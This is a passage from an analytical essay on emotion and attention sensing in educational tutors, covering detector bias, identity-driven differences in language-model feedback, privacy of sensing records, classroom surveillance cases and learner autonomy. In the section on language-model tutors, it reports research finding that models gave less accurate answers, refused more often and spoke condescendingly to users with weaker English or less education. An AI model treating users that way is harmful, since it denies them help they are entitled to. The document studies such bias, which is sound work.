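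The same state can also look different in different people. Bosch and colleagues describe research by Grafsgaard and colleagues in which smiling and raised upper eyelids predicted middle-school students' belief in their own ability, but not college students'. Logged behavior varies too. Some students ask for a hint when they are stuck and others ask a friend, so a detector that relies on hint requests will miss the second group's confusion.

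Biased labels are harder to discover, because a detector that copies an observer's prejudice scores well against that observer's labels. Bias can also come from institutional data. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, reports that Idowu and colleagues studied algorithms that monitor students' progress and traced bias concerning disability, age and gender mainly to such data.

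Finally, base rates can differ even when the detector treats everyone alike. In the physics game, observers recorded frustration in 17.5 per cent of their observations of girls and 7.4 per cent of those of boys. The frustration detector caught 58.8 per cent of frustrated moments overall and wrongly flagged 37.4 per cent of the others. If those error rates applied equally to both groups, 1,000 moments of each would give:

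| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated moments | 175 | 74 |
| Correct alerts | 103 | 44 |
| False alerts | 309 | 346 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 25% | 11% |

An alert about a girl would be more than twice as likely to be right as an alert about a boy, even though the detector made each kind of error at the same rate for both.

Rates of disengagement may also differ between schools. *An Analysis of the Differences in the Frequency of Students' Disengagement* (Baker and Gowda, 2010) compared an urban, a rural and a suburban high school that used the same geometry tutor. Students at the urban school went off task more and made more careless errors. However, the study counted these behaviours with automated detectors, which could have created or exaggerated the difference if they worked differently in the three schools. One school of each kind is also too few to characterise urban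 or rural students in general.

### Skin colour, disability and language

There is little evidence on particular groups. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) asked students who used the mathematics tutor MATHia to answer "Who am I?" twenty times. They then used data from 95 students to test how well log-based affect detectors worked for students with different self-described identities. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys, 0.62 for girls and 0.55 for students who named a particular West African nationality.

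Those gaps deserve a larger study but don't establish bias. The groups contained 13 boys, 21 girls and 18 West African students. Observers recorded confusion about two times for every three students, so each group's figure probably depends on only 9 to 14 observations of confusion. Nasiar and colleagues also treat the differences as signals for follow-up.

They found more differences when they compared students by how they described themselves. The boredom detector's AUC was 0.56 for students who called themselves good students or good at mathematics, and 0.72 for those who wrote nothing about themselves as learners. This may be because confident students keep answering correctly when they are bored, so the log shows little sign of their boredom. A school that checked the detector's accuracy only by race and gender would miss this weakness.

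There is more direct evidence that camera-based systems work less well on darker skin. Nasiar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ashwin and Biswas in which face-based emotion detectors misclassified students with darker skin more often. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's earlier finding that commercial face-analysis systems did particularly badly on images of Black women. Those systems were not detecting boredom, but a program that measures a face poorly is less likely to infer anything from it correctly.

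Which group gets less accurate estimates depends on the training data. Bosch and colleagues describe a small study by Whitehill and colleagues in which an engagement detector trained on 26 Black students had an AUC of 0.729 for Black students and 0.691 for eight white and Asian students.

Nasiar and colleagues cite evidence of bias affecting students with ADHD in models that predict academic performance, which is a different task from detecting attention. A detector that treats fidgeting or looking away as disengagement could plausibly misjudge these students, as well as autistic students who concentrate better without facing the screen. The physics study compared students only by gender and perceived ethnicity, and the MATHia study relied on what students chose to write about themselves. Neither measured accuracy for autistic students or those with ADHD, so the size of this risk is unknown.

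Log-based tutors have a similar difficulty with second-language learners, because a long pause before an answer may be time spent reading the question. With language-model tutors, a student's English is also evidence of who they are, and researchers have begun to measure the consequences.

### Do language-model tutors treat students differently?

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models to act as middle-school English teachers and comment on 600 essays. They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer, which said, for example, that the student was Hispanic, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often under one description than another.

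Feedback on identical essays often contained more praise and less substantive criticism, and assumed limited ability, when the student was labelled by race, language or disability. Students might enjoy the kinder comments but miss the advice they needed to improve. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers also overpraised minority students' work and withheld criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist.

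The method measures wording, so it can't show whether students would have learned less. The distinctive words also depended on the essay topic. The top words for the two topics overlapped by 63 to 72 per cent when the descriptions concerned learning needs and motivation, but by only 24 to 38 per cent when they concerned race and gender. Some of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five tutors teach mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated student. They told each tutor the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, but kept the simulated student's instructions the same. Another model scored whether each tutor located mistakes, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

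Information about language and immigration produced larger gaps than information about gender or income. More capable tutors were not reliably fairer, and the smallest model was the most consistent. Training a model specifically to teach shifted the gaps to different groups and measures but did not remove them.

Some of the individual gaps are probably due to chance. For gender, immigration and language alone, five tutors, three subjects and nine measures (four of them simple counts, such as words per turn) allow 405 comparisons, and about 20 would cross a 95 per cent significance threshold by chance. The broader pattern is more credible than any single result. Real students might also respond differently from simulated ones when a tutor changes its approach.

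There is less evidence about difficulty. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weissburg and colleagues in which models systematically varied their explanations with the student's stated income or disability. Zhao and colleagues say such audits focus on surface features like length and reading level. A simpler explanation can help a student who needs it, but income is a poor guide to which students need one.

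Grades can shift as well. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes Warr's experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples differently when the description of the student's race, social class or school changed. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) cites evidence that feedback can differ by gender in its tone and in how much it supports students' autonomy, even when the requests mean the same thing.

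Most of these experiments state the student's identity outright, which may exaggerate the effects in an ordinary chat. When Tan and colleagues supplied only a name associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. A tutor that passes a bias test using names may therefore fail one using dialect.

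However, explicit labels are realistic in some schools. Tan and colleagues note that education companies can already link academic records to race, gender and family circumstances. Leaving such labels out of a tutor's instructions is an easy precaution, but it could remove information about a disability that a student wants the tutor to accommodate.

A student's English would still be visible to the tutor. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research that tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B with users of different backgrounds. The models gave less accurate answers, refused more often and used more condescending language with people who had lower English proficiency or less education, or who came from outside the United States. Those models are now old, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that language background still affects teaching.

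### What the remedies cost

Pooling data from several groups is the simplest remedy, but it requires labels from each group. Observers in the physics study made about 13 observations per student over two days. At that rate, if 1,500 cases per group is a reasonable minimum, they would need around 115 students from each group. Even then, the larger groups can dominate the pooled data, and the ASSISTments results show that pooling may do little for one population.

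Developers can reduce the labelling by letting software choose which moments people label. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, tested whether it helps to start this process with existing data from other schools. The existing data could help with some selection methods, depending on whether the new school was urban or suburban. Developers can therefore save some work by using old data, but they still need to test in the new school.

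A separate model for each group can learn how that group behaves, but the gains so far are small. In the physics study, detectors built for one perceived ethnicity were on average 1.9 per cent more accurate than general ones, and detectors built for one gender were 1.1 per cent more accurate. Each model has less data to train on, and the software needs a record of which group each student belongs to. A rural girl who is learning English belongs to at least three groups, and many such combinations would include too few students to train a model.

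A fairness penalty keeps one model but changes what it learns to minimise. In simplified form, the training objective becomes:

average error + λ × (gap in error between groups)

A larger λ trades more overall accuracy for a narrower gap. The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so a model can reduce it by getting worse for the group it used to serve well. Fragkiadakis and colleagues tried such penalties for gender and age. The gaps narrowed on the validation data used during development, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new students. When Zhang and colleagues reduced harm for one attribute in their sensing models, they introduced harm for others.

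Some penalties push the predicted scores for male and female students towards the same distribution. If girls really are frustrated more often, as observers judged in the physics game, equalising the scores would mean underestimating girls' frustration or overestimating boys'.

All of these methods also require data on which groups students belong to, at least for testing. Madaio and colleagues warn that collecting this data may threaten the privacy of the groups it is meant to protect. Without it, though, a developer can't tell whether the detector fails those groups.

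### Equal accuracy, unequal benefit

The frustration detector shows why developers can't make every measure equal for girls and boys. When its error rates were the same for both, its alerts were right 25 per cent of the time for girls and 11 per cent for boys. Raising the boys' figure to 25 per cent without missing more of their frustration would require cutting their false-alarm rate from 37 to 14 per cent, which would make the error rates unequal. Madaio and colleagues cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof that several common measures of fairness cannot all hold when the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another, and they argue that choosing among them is a social and political decision.

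Which rate to equalize across student groups depends on what an alert triggers. A school might want equal detection rates when alerts prompt optional hints, but equal false-alarm rates when they prompt reports to teachers, because a false report can do more harm than a needless hint.

Madaio and colleagues object more fundamentally that work on fairness in educational software often assumes the software is beneficial and only its benefits need to be distributed evenly. If a detector mainly helps a school watch and discipline students, making it equally accurate for everyone doesn't make it fair. I think accuracy tests are still useful, because without one nobody would have known that the ASSISTments detectors failed rural students. But testing a detector's accuracy can't replace testing how the tutor uses its estimates.

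A tutor that estimates every student's state equally well may still help some less than others if it has only one response to confusion. A long written explanation, for example, may help a fluent reader but further confuse a student who is still learning English. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what each group learned, as the Taipei programming trial did for beginners and more experienced students.

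## What records does sensing create, and who can use them?

Suppose Ana's tutor uses a webcam as well as its log, and her school has bought a dashboard that shows teachers how each student is doing. Her forty-second pause over 3(x − 4) = 18 can then produce five kinds of record.

| Record | What it might contain | Who may hold it | What else it could reveal or be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Video, clicks, anything she types | Her laptop, the vendor, and the company whose language model writes the replies | Her home, who else is in the room, an illness, a private remark |
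| Features | "Brow lowered for 6 seconds", "no input for 40 seconds" | Her laptop or the vendor | How fast she reads, a tic or tremor, training data for other products |
| Estimate | Confused, 0.7 | The vendor, and the school if the dashboard displays it | A judgement of her ability or effort |
| Stored profile | "Often confused by brackets, gives up easily" | The vendor and the school | Choosing students for a class or course |
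| Report | A weekly score or an alert | Her teachers, the head, her parents | Marks, discipline, comparison with classmates |

The later records are much smaller than the video and easier to use. A teacher can read a weekly score at a glance, but she doesn't have time to watch forty seconds of video for every pause. She can't tell from the score that it is based partly on a pause in which Ana may have been thinking hard.

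### Why an estimate is new information

Software can combine a year of a student's clicks into a claim that she is easily bored, which she never told anyone and may not believe. Yet few students would mind a classmate knowing about any one of those clicks, such as opening a hint at 10:14. Researchers used ASSISTments logs in this way to predict college enrolment, years after the students had done the exercises. A school that keeps its logs could therefore use them later to make inferences that nobody has thought of yet.

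A wrong estimate that Ana was bored is still a record about her, and people may treat her as if it were true. It is also harder to correct than a wrong date of birth, because her only evidence against it is her own word.

### What a chat can disclose

A camera might record that Ana looks unhappy, but in a chat she might write that she can't concentrate because her mother is in hospital. That message discloses her state, its cause and another person's health, and deleting Ana's name from the transcript wouldn't remove those details.

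Text is easy to search. Someone could search a year of transcripts in seconds and find every student who mentioned a divorce, but finding every sad student in a year of video would require a detector that is often wrong. If the tutor uses another company's language model, that company normally receives the messages too.

Transcripts are also useful to researchers, who have already labelled the StudyChat conversations for confusion and for how much help the chatbot gave. A student who agrees to share a chat can't foresee every label others will later attach to it. Unlike transcripts, cameras also record people who have typed nothing, including classmates and family.

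### Cameras above the blackboard

Some of the best-documented sensing systems monitor whole classes instead of adapting a tutor to one learner, but they create the same kinds of records. Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* describes two such systems in Chinese schools around 2018.

The first, Hanwang Education's Class Care System, photographed the class once a second and sent the images to a server, where software identified each student and classified them as listening, answering, writing, interacting or sleeping. Teachers and parents could see weekly scores and classroom photographs in an app. The company blurred other children's faces in the photographs shown to parents. One report said a student was focused for 94.08 per cent of class time, compared with an average of 84.64 per cent for his year group.

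Those decimals come from the number of photographs, about 2,400 in a 40-minute lesson, and don't make the measure of focus more accurate. An education researcher told Sixth Tone that a student with his head in his desk may be looking for a pen. The principal of one of the seven pilot schools said the system was "not very useful".

Hanwang's general manager said schools couldn't use the system without students' consent. But a teacher at Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing confirmed that the school had not told its students about it. A Hanwang technician said the company could only suggest that schools ask students. The students had still sat for "face sampling", which schools repeated every couple of months because teenagers' faces change.

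The second system, which the surveillance company Hikvision built for Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, tracked six behaviours and seven facial expressions. According to Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*, it could also alert the teacher to inattentive students. A screen on the classroom wall displayed each student's score, and another in the hallway compared classes. The school's leaders praised the results. But public scores give students a reason to look attentive, so scores could rise without students learning more. The school later stopped scoring expressions and said it would deduct points only when a student lay on the desk.

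Hangzhou No. 11 also used face recognition for canteen payments, library loans and vending machines. Once a school can recognise every student's face, it can add other uses without installing a new kind of technology.

### Headbands that claim to measure attention

The Focus 1 headband, from the US-Chinese company BrainCo, has electrodes that detect electrical activity in the brain. Quartz reported that the company advertised it as measuring how closely students paid attention, with the results going to a teacher's computer or a mobile app.

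A primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, received 50 headbands as a gift from a former pupil, whom media reports named as a BrainCo investor. The school suspended their use in 2019 after a public outcry. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*, a local education official said parents had known about the headbands and had not objected. According to a second South China Morning Post report, the trial stopped at parents' request. The two reports also differ on whether pupils wore the headbands once or twice a week.

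BrainCo said that teachers saw only the class's average attention and that parents saw no reports. But a coloured light on each headband showed the wearer's supposed attention level, so anyone in the room could still compare individual children.

The company also kept data. Its founder said it uploaded everything to an encrypted cloud database, according to Yicai Global's *BrainCo Boss Says Neuro Headgear Is for Helping Kids Learn, Not Surveillance*. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading the data but doesn't limit what the company does with it. NextShark's *American Startup Has Used Brain-Reading Headbands on 10,000 Chinese Students So Far* quotes him as telling The Independent that the goal for the first 20,000 devices was to "capture data from 1.2 million people".

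Hunterbrook Media later alleged in *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* that Chinese government bodies and a sanctioned military contractor had quietly funded BrainCo while it gathered brain data from schoolchildren and athletes. I treat this as an allegation because Hunterbrook has ties to investors, who may profit from such stories. The article doesn't show that any child's data reached those funders.

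The official in Jinhua said that feedback on the headband had been good, but that does not show the headband is accurate. Other EEG detectors did little better than chance at recognising mind wandering in new students.

### Facial software in Hong Kong

CNN (2021) reported that 83 Hong Kong schools used the emotion software 4 Little Trees, up from 34 a year earlier. The program adapted to individual students, including when they worked at home. It measured points on students' faces through the camera and classified their emotions, such as happiness, sadness, anger, surprise or fear. It also recorded their answer times and marks, reported on their motivation, and forecast their grades.

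The founder, Viola Lam, claimed 85 per cent accuracy and said that students who used the program did 10 per cent better in exams. Neither figure means much without the base rates and details of the comparison group. CNN's list of emotions doesn't include boredom or confusion.

Lam said that the software stored facial muscle data but not video. Not storing video protects students from someone later looking at their faces or bedrooms, but does much less to protect them from a teacher who believes a wrong report about their motivation.

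### Nanjing University and other recent cases

In November 2026, a screenshot from a lecture hall at Nanjing University spread online. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it showed camera images above a row of statistics: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 per cent. That rate equals 88 of the 95 students with their heads up, so one more student looking down to take notes would lower it by about a percentage point. The university had reportedly installed the 31-million-yuan system in 113 rooms that summer.

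According to the commentary *一流学府何必强求抬头率？* (沈, 2026), a teacher told a class that attendance data from the system would affect their marks and could bar them from the exam. On 4 November the university denied any link with marks. It said that it no longer calculated the heads-up rate and was only planning to test attendance counting that term. It also said that the system did not collect facial or other biometric data for teaching without authorisation, the business news site Caixin reported in *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (财新网, 2026).

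However, China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) reported in *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026) that the university's tender had required face detection, automatic roll call and calculation of the heads-up rate. The tender and the denial could both be accurate, because a university can buy features and leave them switched off, but students can't tell from their seats which ones are on.

The system could reportedly also track whether lecturers were standing or sitting and flag "sensitive words" in class discussions. Equipment that a university buys to measure engagement could therefore help it monitor what people say.

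Several other Chinese universities use similar systems, and one claimed that students' attention rose by 14 per cent, according to 何 (2026, *壹快评｜大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*). If that university judged attention by raised heads, students may have raised their heads more often without paying more attention.

Two projects elsewhere could create more sensitive records. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University says teachers using its EmoSense platform may be able to identify students who repeatedly report anxiety or frustration, and it expects broader use in schools in the coming year (NTU, 2026). Innovation Hub's *SEN classroom* describes a system that analyses video and vital signs from students with special educational needs, with trials in Hong Kong and Singapore. A record of vital signs might reveal a medical condition as well as a reaction to a lesson.

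### When companies lose the records

In October 2026, California warned families that hackers had copied student records from Educational Testing Service, the contractor that runs the state's school tests. The records covered students enrolled since 2023 and some who had left as long ago as 2006, according to *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026). They included addresses, countries of origin, types of disability, testing accommodations and, for some students, test results. *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported that the theft affected millions of people.

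Mathspace, an online mathematics platform, is more like Ana's tutor. Hackers downloaded account data on 1.08 million of its students, parents and staff in Australia and New Zealand, according to *Mathspace Data Breach Affects 1.08 Million Students, Parents and Staff* (Waqas, 2026). They exploited a flaw in Metabase, a tool for analysing and displaying data. Such tools are attractive targets because they often need access to many people's records.

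Other education companies had breaches in the same few months. Frontline Education told regulators that an August breach affected more than 3 million school staff and students, while earlier filings had suggested 1.3 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*). Intruders also got into College Board's financial aid system and Turnitin's plagiarism detectors in separate incidents (Merod, 2026, *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data*).

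The data that California and Mathspace described as stolen did not include estimates of boredom or confusion. But a tutoring company might store such estimates with its other student records, where a similar flaw could expose them. If a record that Ana was often anxious at thirteen were stolen, she couldn't change it as she could a password.

### Keeping the data on the device

One protection is to do the sensing on Ana's laptop. The program analyses each few seconds of video, passes its estimate to the tutor and deletes the video. Nothing has to leave the laptop if the whole tutor runs there, but if the laptop uploads the estimate, the vendor still receives the data that a school or advertiser would find easiest to use.

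Developers also want to improve their detectors, which usually means collecting many people's data in one place. Federated learning is a way to avoid this:

1. A central server sends the same model to every laptop.
2. Each laptop adjusts its copy using its own student's data.
3. The laptops send back the adjustments, but not the data.
4. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model and starts again.

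If three laptops change one of the model's numbers by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the server changes it by the average, +0.02. The server never receives recordings of the students' faces or voices.

Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, tested federated learning with 150 university students in Ecuador. Their system, connected to the course platform Moodle, used students' own phones, tablets and laptops to estimate emotions from faces, voices and written work. The students consented, and could withdraw and have their data deleted. Measured against the study's own labels, the system's precision was 87 per cent.

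This design protects students' images and recordings if someone breaches the central server, because the server doesn't store them. It protects written work less, because Moodle already stores it. The system extracts students' posts from Moodle's database and analyses them for emotion.

It also does not keep the resulting estimates private. The paper describes teachers' reports as anonymous and aggregated, but its sample screen shows the instructor a single forum post with a detected emotion, such as anxiety, and a confidence score. A teacher could recognise the writer from the post, even without a name. The label might also be wrong, since two educational psychologists who checked 120 cases agreed with only about 70 per cent of the anxiety labels.

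Gutiérrez and colleagues also plotted each student's academic performance against that student's dominant emotion. This required linking emotion estimates to individual results, although the paper says that emotional data never leaves the device. The raw recordings may well have stayed on the device, but a file listing who was mostly frustrated and who got low grades would be at least as sensitive.

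The adjustments can contain information about a student because they are calculated from her data. The researchers encrypted the adjustments on their way to the server, but the server has to decrypt them to calculate an ordinary average. To keep individual adjustments hidden, developers can add random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, if Ana's laptop adds 5 to its adjustment and a classmate's subtracts 5, the server can calculate the correct total without receiving either student's actual adjustment. The researchers did not test what the adjustments in their study could reveal.

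Participation rose by 15 per cent and grades by 12 per cent after the system was introduced. These figures compare one semester with another, without a control group or significance tests, so they don't show that detecting emotions helped.

### Coarser reports and shorter memories

A school can reduce what a report reveals by giving teachers only class averages, but these can still expose individuals if teachers can filter them. Suppose a dashboard shows average confusion of 0.30 for a class of 25, and 0.28 for the 24 students who don't get extra time in exams. The remaining student's score must be 25 × 0.30 − 24 × 0.28 = 0.78. Schools can prevent this by setting a minimum size both for the groups they report and for any group left out. Such limits make it harder to check whether a detector works for small groups of students, which is one reason to test that in a separate study.

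A tutor also can't use averages to decide whether to help Ana. It needs an estimate of how she feels, but only for a few minutes. If it deletes these estimates after each lesson, neither her teacher nor a hacker can get them later. Deletion is less complete once developers have trained a model on her data, because removing the original files doesn't change the model.

Estimates of knowledge have to last longer, but they don't always require a full history of answers. With Bayesian knowledge tracing, the tutor could delete each of Ana's answers after using it to update the estimate, whereas attention-based models require past answers to be kept. Developers who want to retrain either kind of model also have reason to keep every answer, though they could ask a smaller group of students for permission to use their answers.

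## Does adaptation leave the learner in charge?

Deleting Ana's video after each lesson protects her from hackers, but during the lesson a program still watches her, decides when she needs help and picks her next problem. Students may behave differently when a program watches them. A tutor that steps in unasked may take over decisions that students need to practise making. The tutor may also narrow what it offers Ana based on an estimate she can't see. Evidence for one of these problems doesn't establish the others, because a tutor can interrupt too often without using a camera, or use one and still leave every decision about help to the student.

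### Behaving for an observer

The clearest measurements involve human observers instead of cameras. *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect* (Liu, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) used log-based detectors to compare the same ASSISTments students on days with and without BROMP observers in their classrooms.

| Share of activity | Other days | Days with observers |
|---|---|---|
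| Engaged concentration (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Off-task behaviour (median) | 29.9% | 27.0% |
| Gaming the system (mean) | 3% | 2% |
| Frustration (mean) | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The falls were statistically significant, the rise in concentration was borderline, and boredom did not change. The detectors use only the log, so the difference is in how students worked, not just in how attentive they looked. The observers may not have caused all of it, though, because the observation days weren't chosen at random and the logs from other days may include homework. The off-task detector flagged any action that took more than 80 seconds, and such pauses are probably more common at home.

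BROMP observers wear plain colours and avoid eye contact so that students forget about them. A camera that runs all year might affect students' behaviour more, or students might get used to it. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which observation didn't change people's hand-washing or the behaviour of wild monkeys that were used to it. But they also cite one in which people changed what they posted on social media after learning that someone was monitoring it.

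The social media result is the closest to a chat with a tutor. Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* quotes a contractor who reviewed students' private messages and saw them warn each other not to talk in certain ways. A student who censors herself like this with a language-model tutor gives it less evidence that she is confused.

### What students think of sensing

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, asked 132 Australian university students to watch six videos of a learning program and imagine using it. In two videos, which didn't mention sensing, the program responded to a struggling student with either a hint on the screen or a notice that a teacher was coming. In the other four, students learned that the program was tracking their gaze to detect attention or reading their faces to detect emotion, and it then gave a hint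 or called the teacher. After each video, they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | Hint, no sensing mentioned | Teacher, no sensing mentioned | Hint, sensing disclosed | Teacher, sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about learning (higher is better) | 3.47 | 3.09 | 2.73 | 2.29 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.86 |
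| I feel anxious | 2.22 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 4.50 |

Overall, beliefs about learning fell from 3.28 to 2.51 when the videos disclosed sensing, and anxiety rose from 3.03 to 4.22. The researchers had expected students to mind gaze tracking less than face reading, but the ratings for the two were almost identical. In written comments, 78 students described discomfort at constant monitoring. One expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive". Another, who is autistic, expected unusual facial expressions to attract unnecessary attention.

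Having the tutor call a teacher raised students' anxiety almost as much as disclosing a camera did. Students wanted to choose when to ask for help, and some feared embarrassment in front of classmates. Even when only the teacher sees an alert, classmates can see whose desk she walks to. But alerts to teachers improved learning in the Lumilo trial, so designers face a trade-off between learning and students' comfort.

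The students then compared six ethical concerns in pairs and chose the more worrying one each time. Each concern appeared in 660 comparisons.

| Concern | What worried students | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Having no choice about whether and how the technology is used | 515 |
| Privacy | Not controlling the private information it holds | 462 |
| Transparency | Not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions | 269 |
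| Benefit to learning | It doesn't help students learn effectively | 261 |
| Accuracy | It wrongly determines when students need help | 248 |
| Fairness | It doesn't treat students equally | 240 |

These totals add up to 1,995, although 132 students making 15 choices each would give 1,980. An error of that size couldn't change the top two places but could reorder the other four. Accuracy ranked low, but 58 students raised doubts about it in their comments, so the low rank doesn't mean that students trusted the estimates.

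The study measured first reactions to an imagined program among adults in one country, and none of them had to solve a problem with it. The videos that disclosed sensing always came last, so students judged them against the more comfortable versions they had just seen. Because the earlier videos didn't explain how the program knew a student was stuck, the results don't show how students would feel about a tutor that openly used their clicks.

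A survey of younger students suggests that they would mind this less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 Chinese secondary students what information a mathematics tutor could use. About 75 per cent would let it use their solution steps and 73 per cent their common mistakes, but only 55 per cent would let it use how long they had been stuck, and 35 per cent whether they were paying attention. Only 23 per cent wanted the tutor to step in when they were distracted, compared with 74 per cent when they were stuck partway through a problem.

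### Who should notice that Ana is stuck?

In an exam, Ana will have to notice her own confusion and decide whether to keep trying. With a teacher or a chatbot, she will have to work out what to ask. If her tutor always does these things for her, she gets no practice at them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) explains that too little help can leave students stuck, while too much can replace the thinking that learning requires. Researchers call this trade-off the assistance dilemma.

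Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, tested whether the student or the tutor should decide when to give a hint. They had 72 eighth-graders work on two algebra topics in ASSISTments. For one topic, students got a hint whenever they made an error, and for the other they got one only when they asked. Among the 61 who completed both, scores rose by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 points with automatic hints.

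The difference is only about four tenths of a question on a four-question test, after a single class period. The students were also long used to requesting hints and had never received them unasked. The automatic version responded to every error, including slips, so a tutor that waited for better evidence might have done less harm.

The main counterargument is that novices often misjudge their own needs. Razzaq and Heffernan cite one study in which students often did not ask for a hint after several errors, and another that classed 72 per cent of students' actions as unproductive help-seeking.

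Students can also misjudge how much the help taught them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did worse than their classmates on a later exam without it. Yet they felt they had learned just as much, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

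Even students who judge correctly may not act on their judgment. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 members of chess clubs, about half of them 18 or younger. Everyone received automatic tips at key moments in training games, and a randomly chosen group could also click a button for more help. The group with the button improved by 30 per cent and the other group by 64 per cent. Students with the button made about five requests per game in the first week and eleven by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and some said that clicking made success less satisfying. The harm to learning was smaller for more motivated players, but not for more skilled ones.

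In the chess study, the button let students choose when to get help, but it could also reveal the best move, which the automatic tips did not. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the ASSISTments one. A group that could request only the milder tips would have shown whether choice or ready-made answers caused the worse result.

In another trial, more freedom worked better. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 university students who had 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only after ten minutes of reading, and some not at all. Students with constant access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066), although the researchers had predicted that the delay would help. The students who waited sent a burst of long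 messages as soon as the chatbot appeared, while those with constant access used it gradually.

A 25-minute session gives students little time to form the habit that developed over twelve weeks of chess. The chatbot also mainly helped students who reported less procrastination. The most plausible reading of these trials is that students can often choose when to get help, but that a tutor should limit how much of the answer it reveals.

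### Help a student can refuse

The obvious compromise is to offer help without imposing it. When Li and colleagues asked what a tutor should do if it could detect that a student was stuck, 52 per cent chose small hints first and more help later. Another 24 per cent wanted help only on request, 20 per cent welcomed reminders or help they hadn't asked for, and 3 per cent wanted to be told the correct answer. The chess players give us a reason to doubt that last figure, since they also knew that easy answers were bad for them.

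*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) tested a restrained form of unrequested help. In the online study, 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper beneath a phone camera. One group had a tutor that couldn't see the paper, another had a tutor that saw it only when the learner sent a message, and a third had a tutor that watched throughout and could speak first. The third tutor checked the page a median of 127 times per person and stayed silent after 96 per cent of its checks. Nearly all of its 167 unrequested messages pointed out a visible error.

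People who received these messages generally found them supportive and not disruptive, and all three groups felt in control of which step to try next. Of the 32 recipients, 11 wanted more messages. Some learners had found it hard work to ask for help, and one had not realised anything was wrong until the tutor pointed it out. But six people, all with tutors that could see their work, worried about relying on the tutor.

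The three groups' final scores did not differ detectably, although the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. The tutor seemed to help people with little prior knowledge more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026), a study of human tutors, found a similar pattern for weaker students, which was also not significant.

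Giving students hints they didn't request doesn't necessarily make them ask for help sooner. In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, a study of a logic tutor, one group got automatic hints when a model predicted they needed them, an average of 28 per student. When these students asked for another hint, they had worked on the step for a median of 44 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for students who got hints only on request. This doesn't show that they became more patient, because the automatic hints may have come at the moments when they would otherwise have asked quickly.

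Designers could also make solutions slower to get. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* suggests a 30-second wait or a limit on requests per session. Students would at least have to attempt the problem, but the chatbot trial shows that a delay can backfire, so designers would need to test how long the wait should be.

A tutor can also teach students to seek help well. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, describes a system of the same name that comments on how students use hints instead of deciding for them. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, reports a classroom study in which this feedback led students to use hints more deliberately. A newer system, *HelpCoach* (2026), guides students towards more targeted questions for an AI. Its users felt it improved their self-regulation, but their questionnaire scores changed no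 more than those of the comparison group.

Letting the student start the sensing herself is the camera equivalent of a hint button. Han and colleagues propose that a program ask her before a difficult task whether she wants sensing on, and ask again before it shares anything with her teacher. They did not test this. The calculus study gave learners more control in another way, by having them set up the phone themselves and point it at their work instead of their faces.

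### A model Ana can argue with

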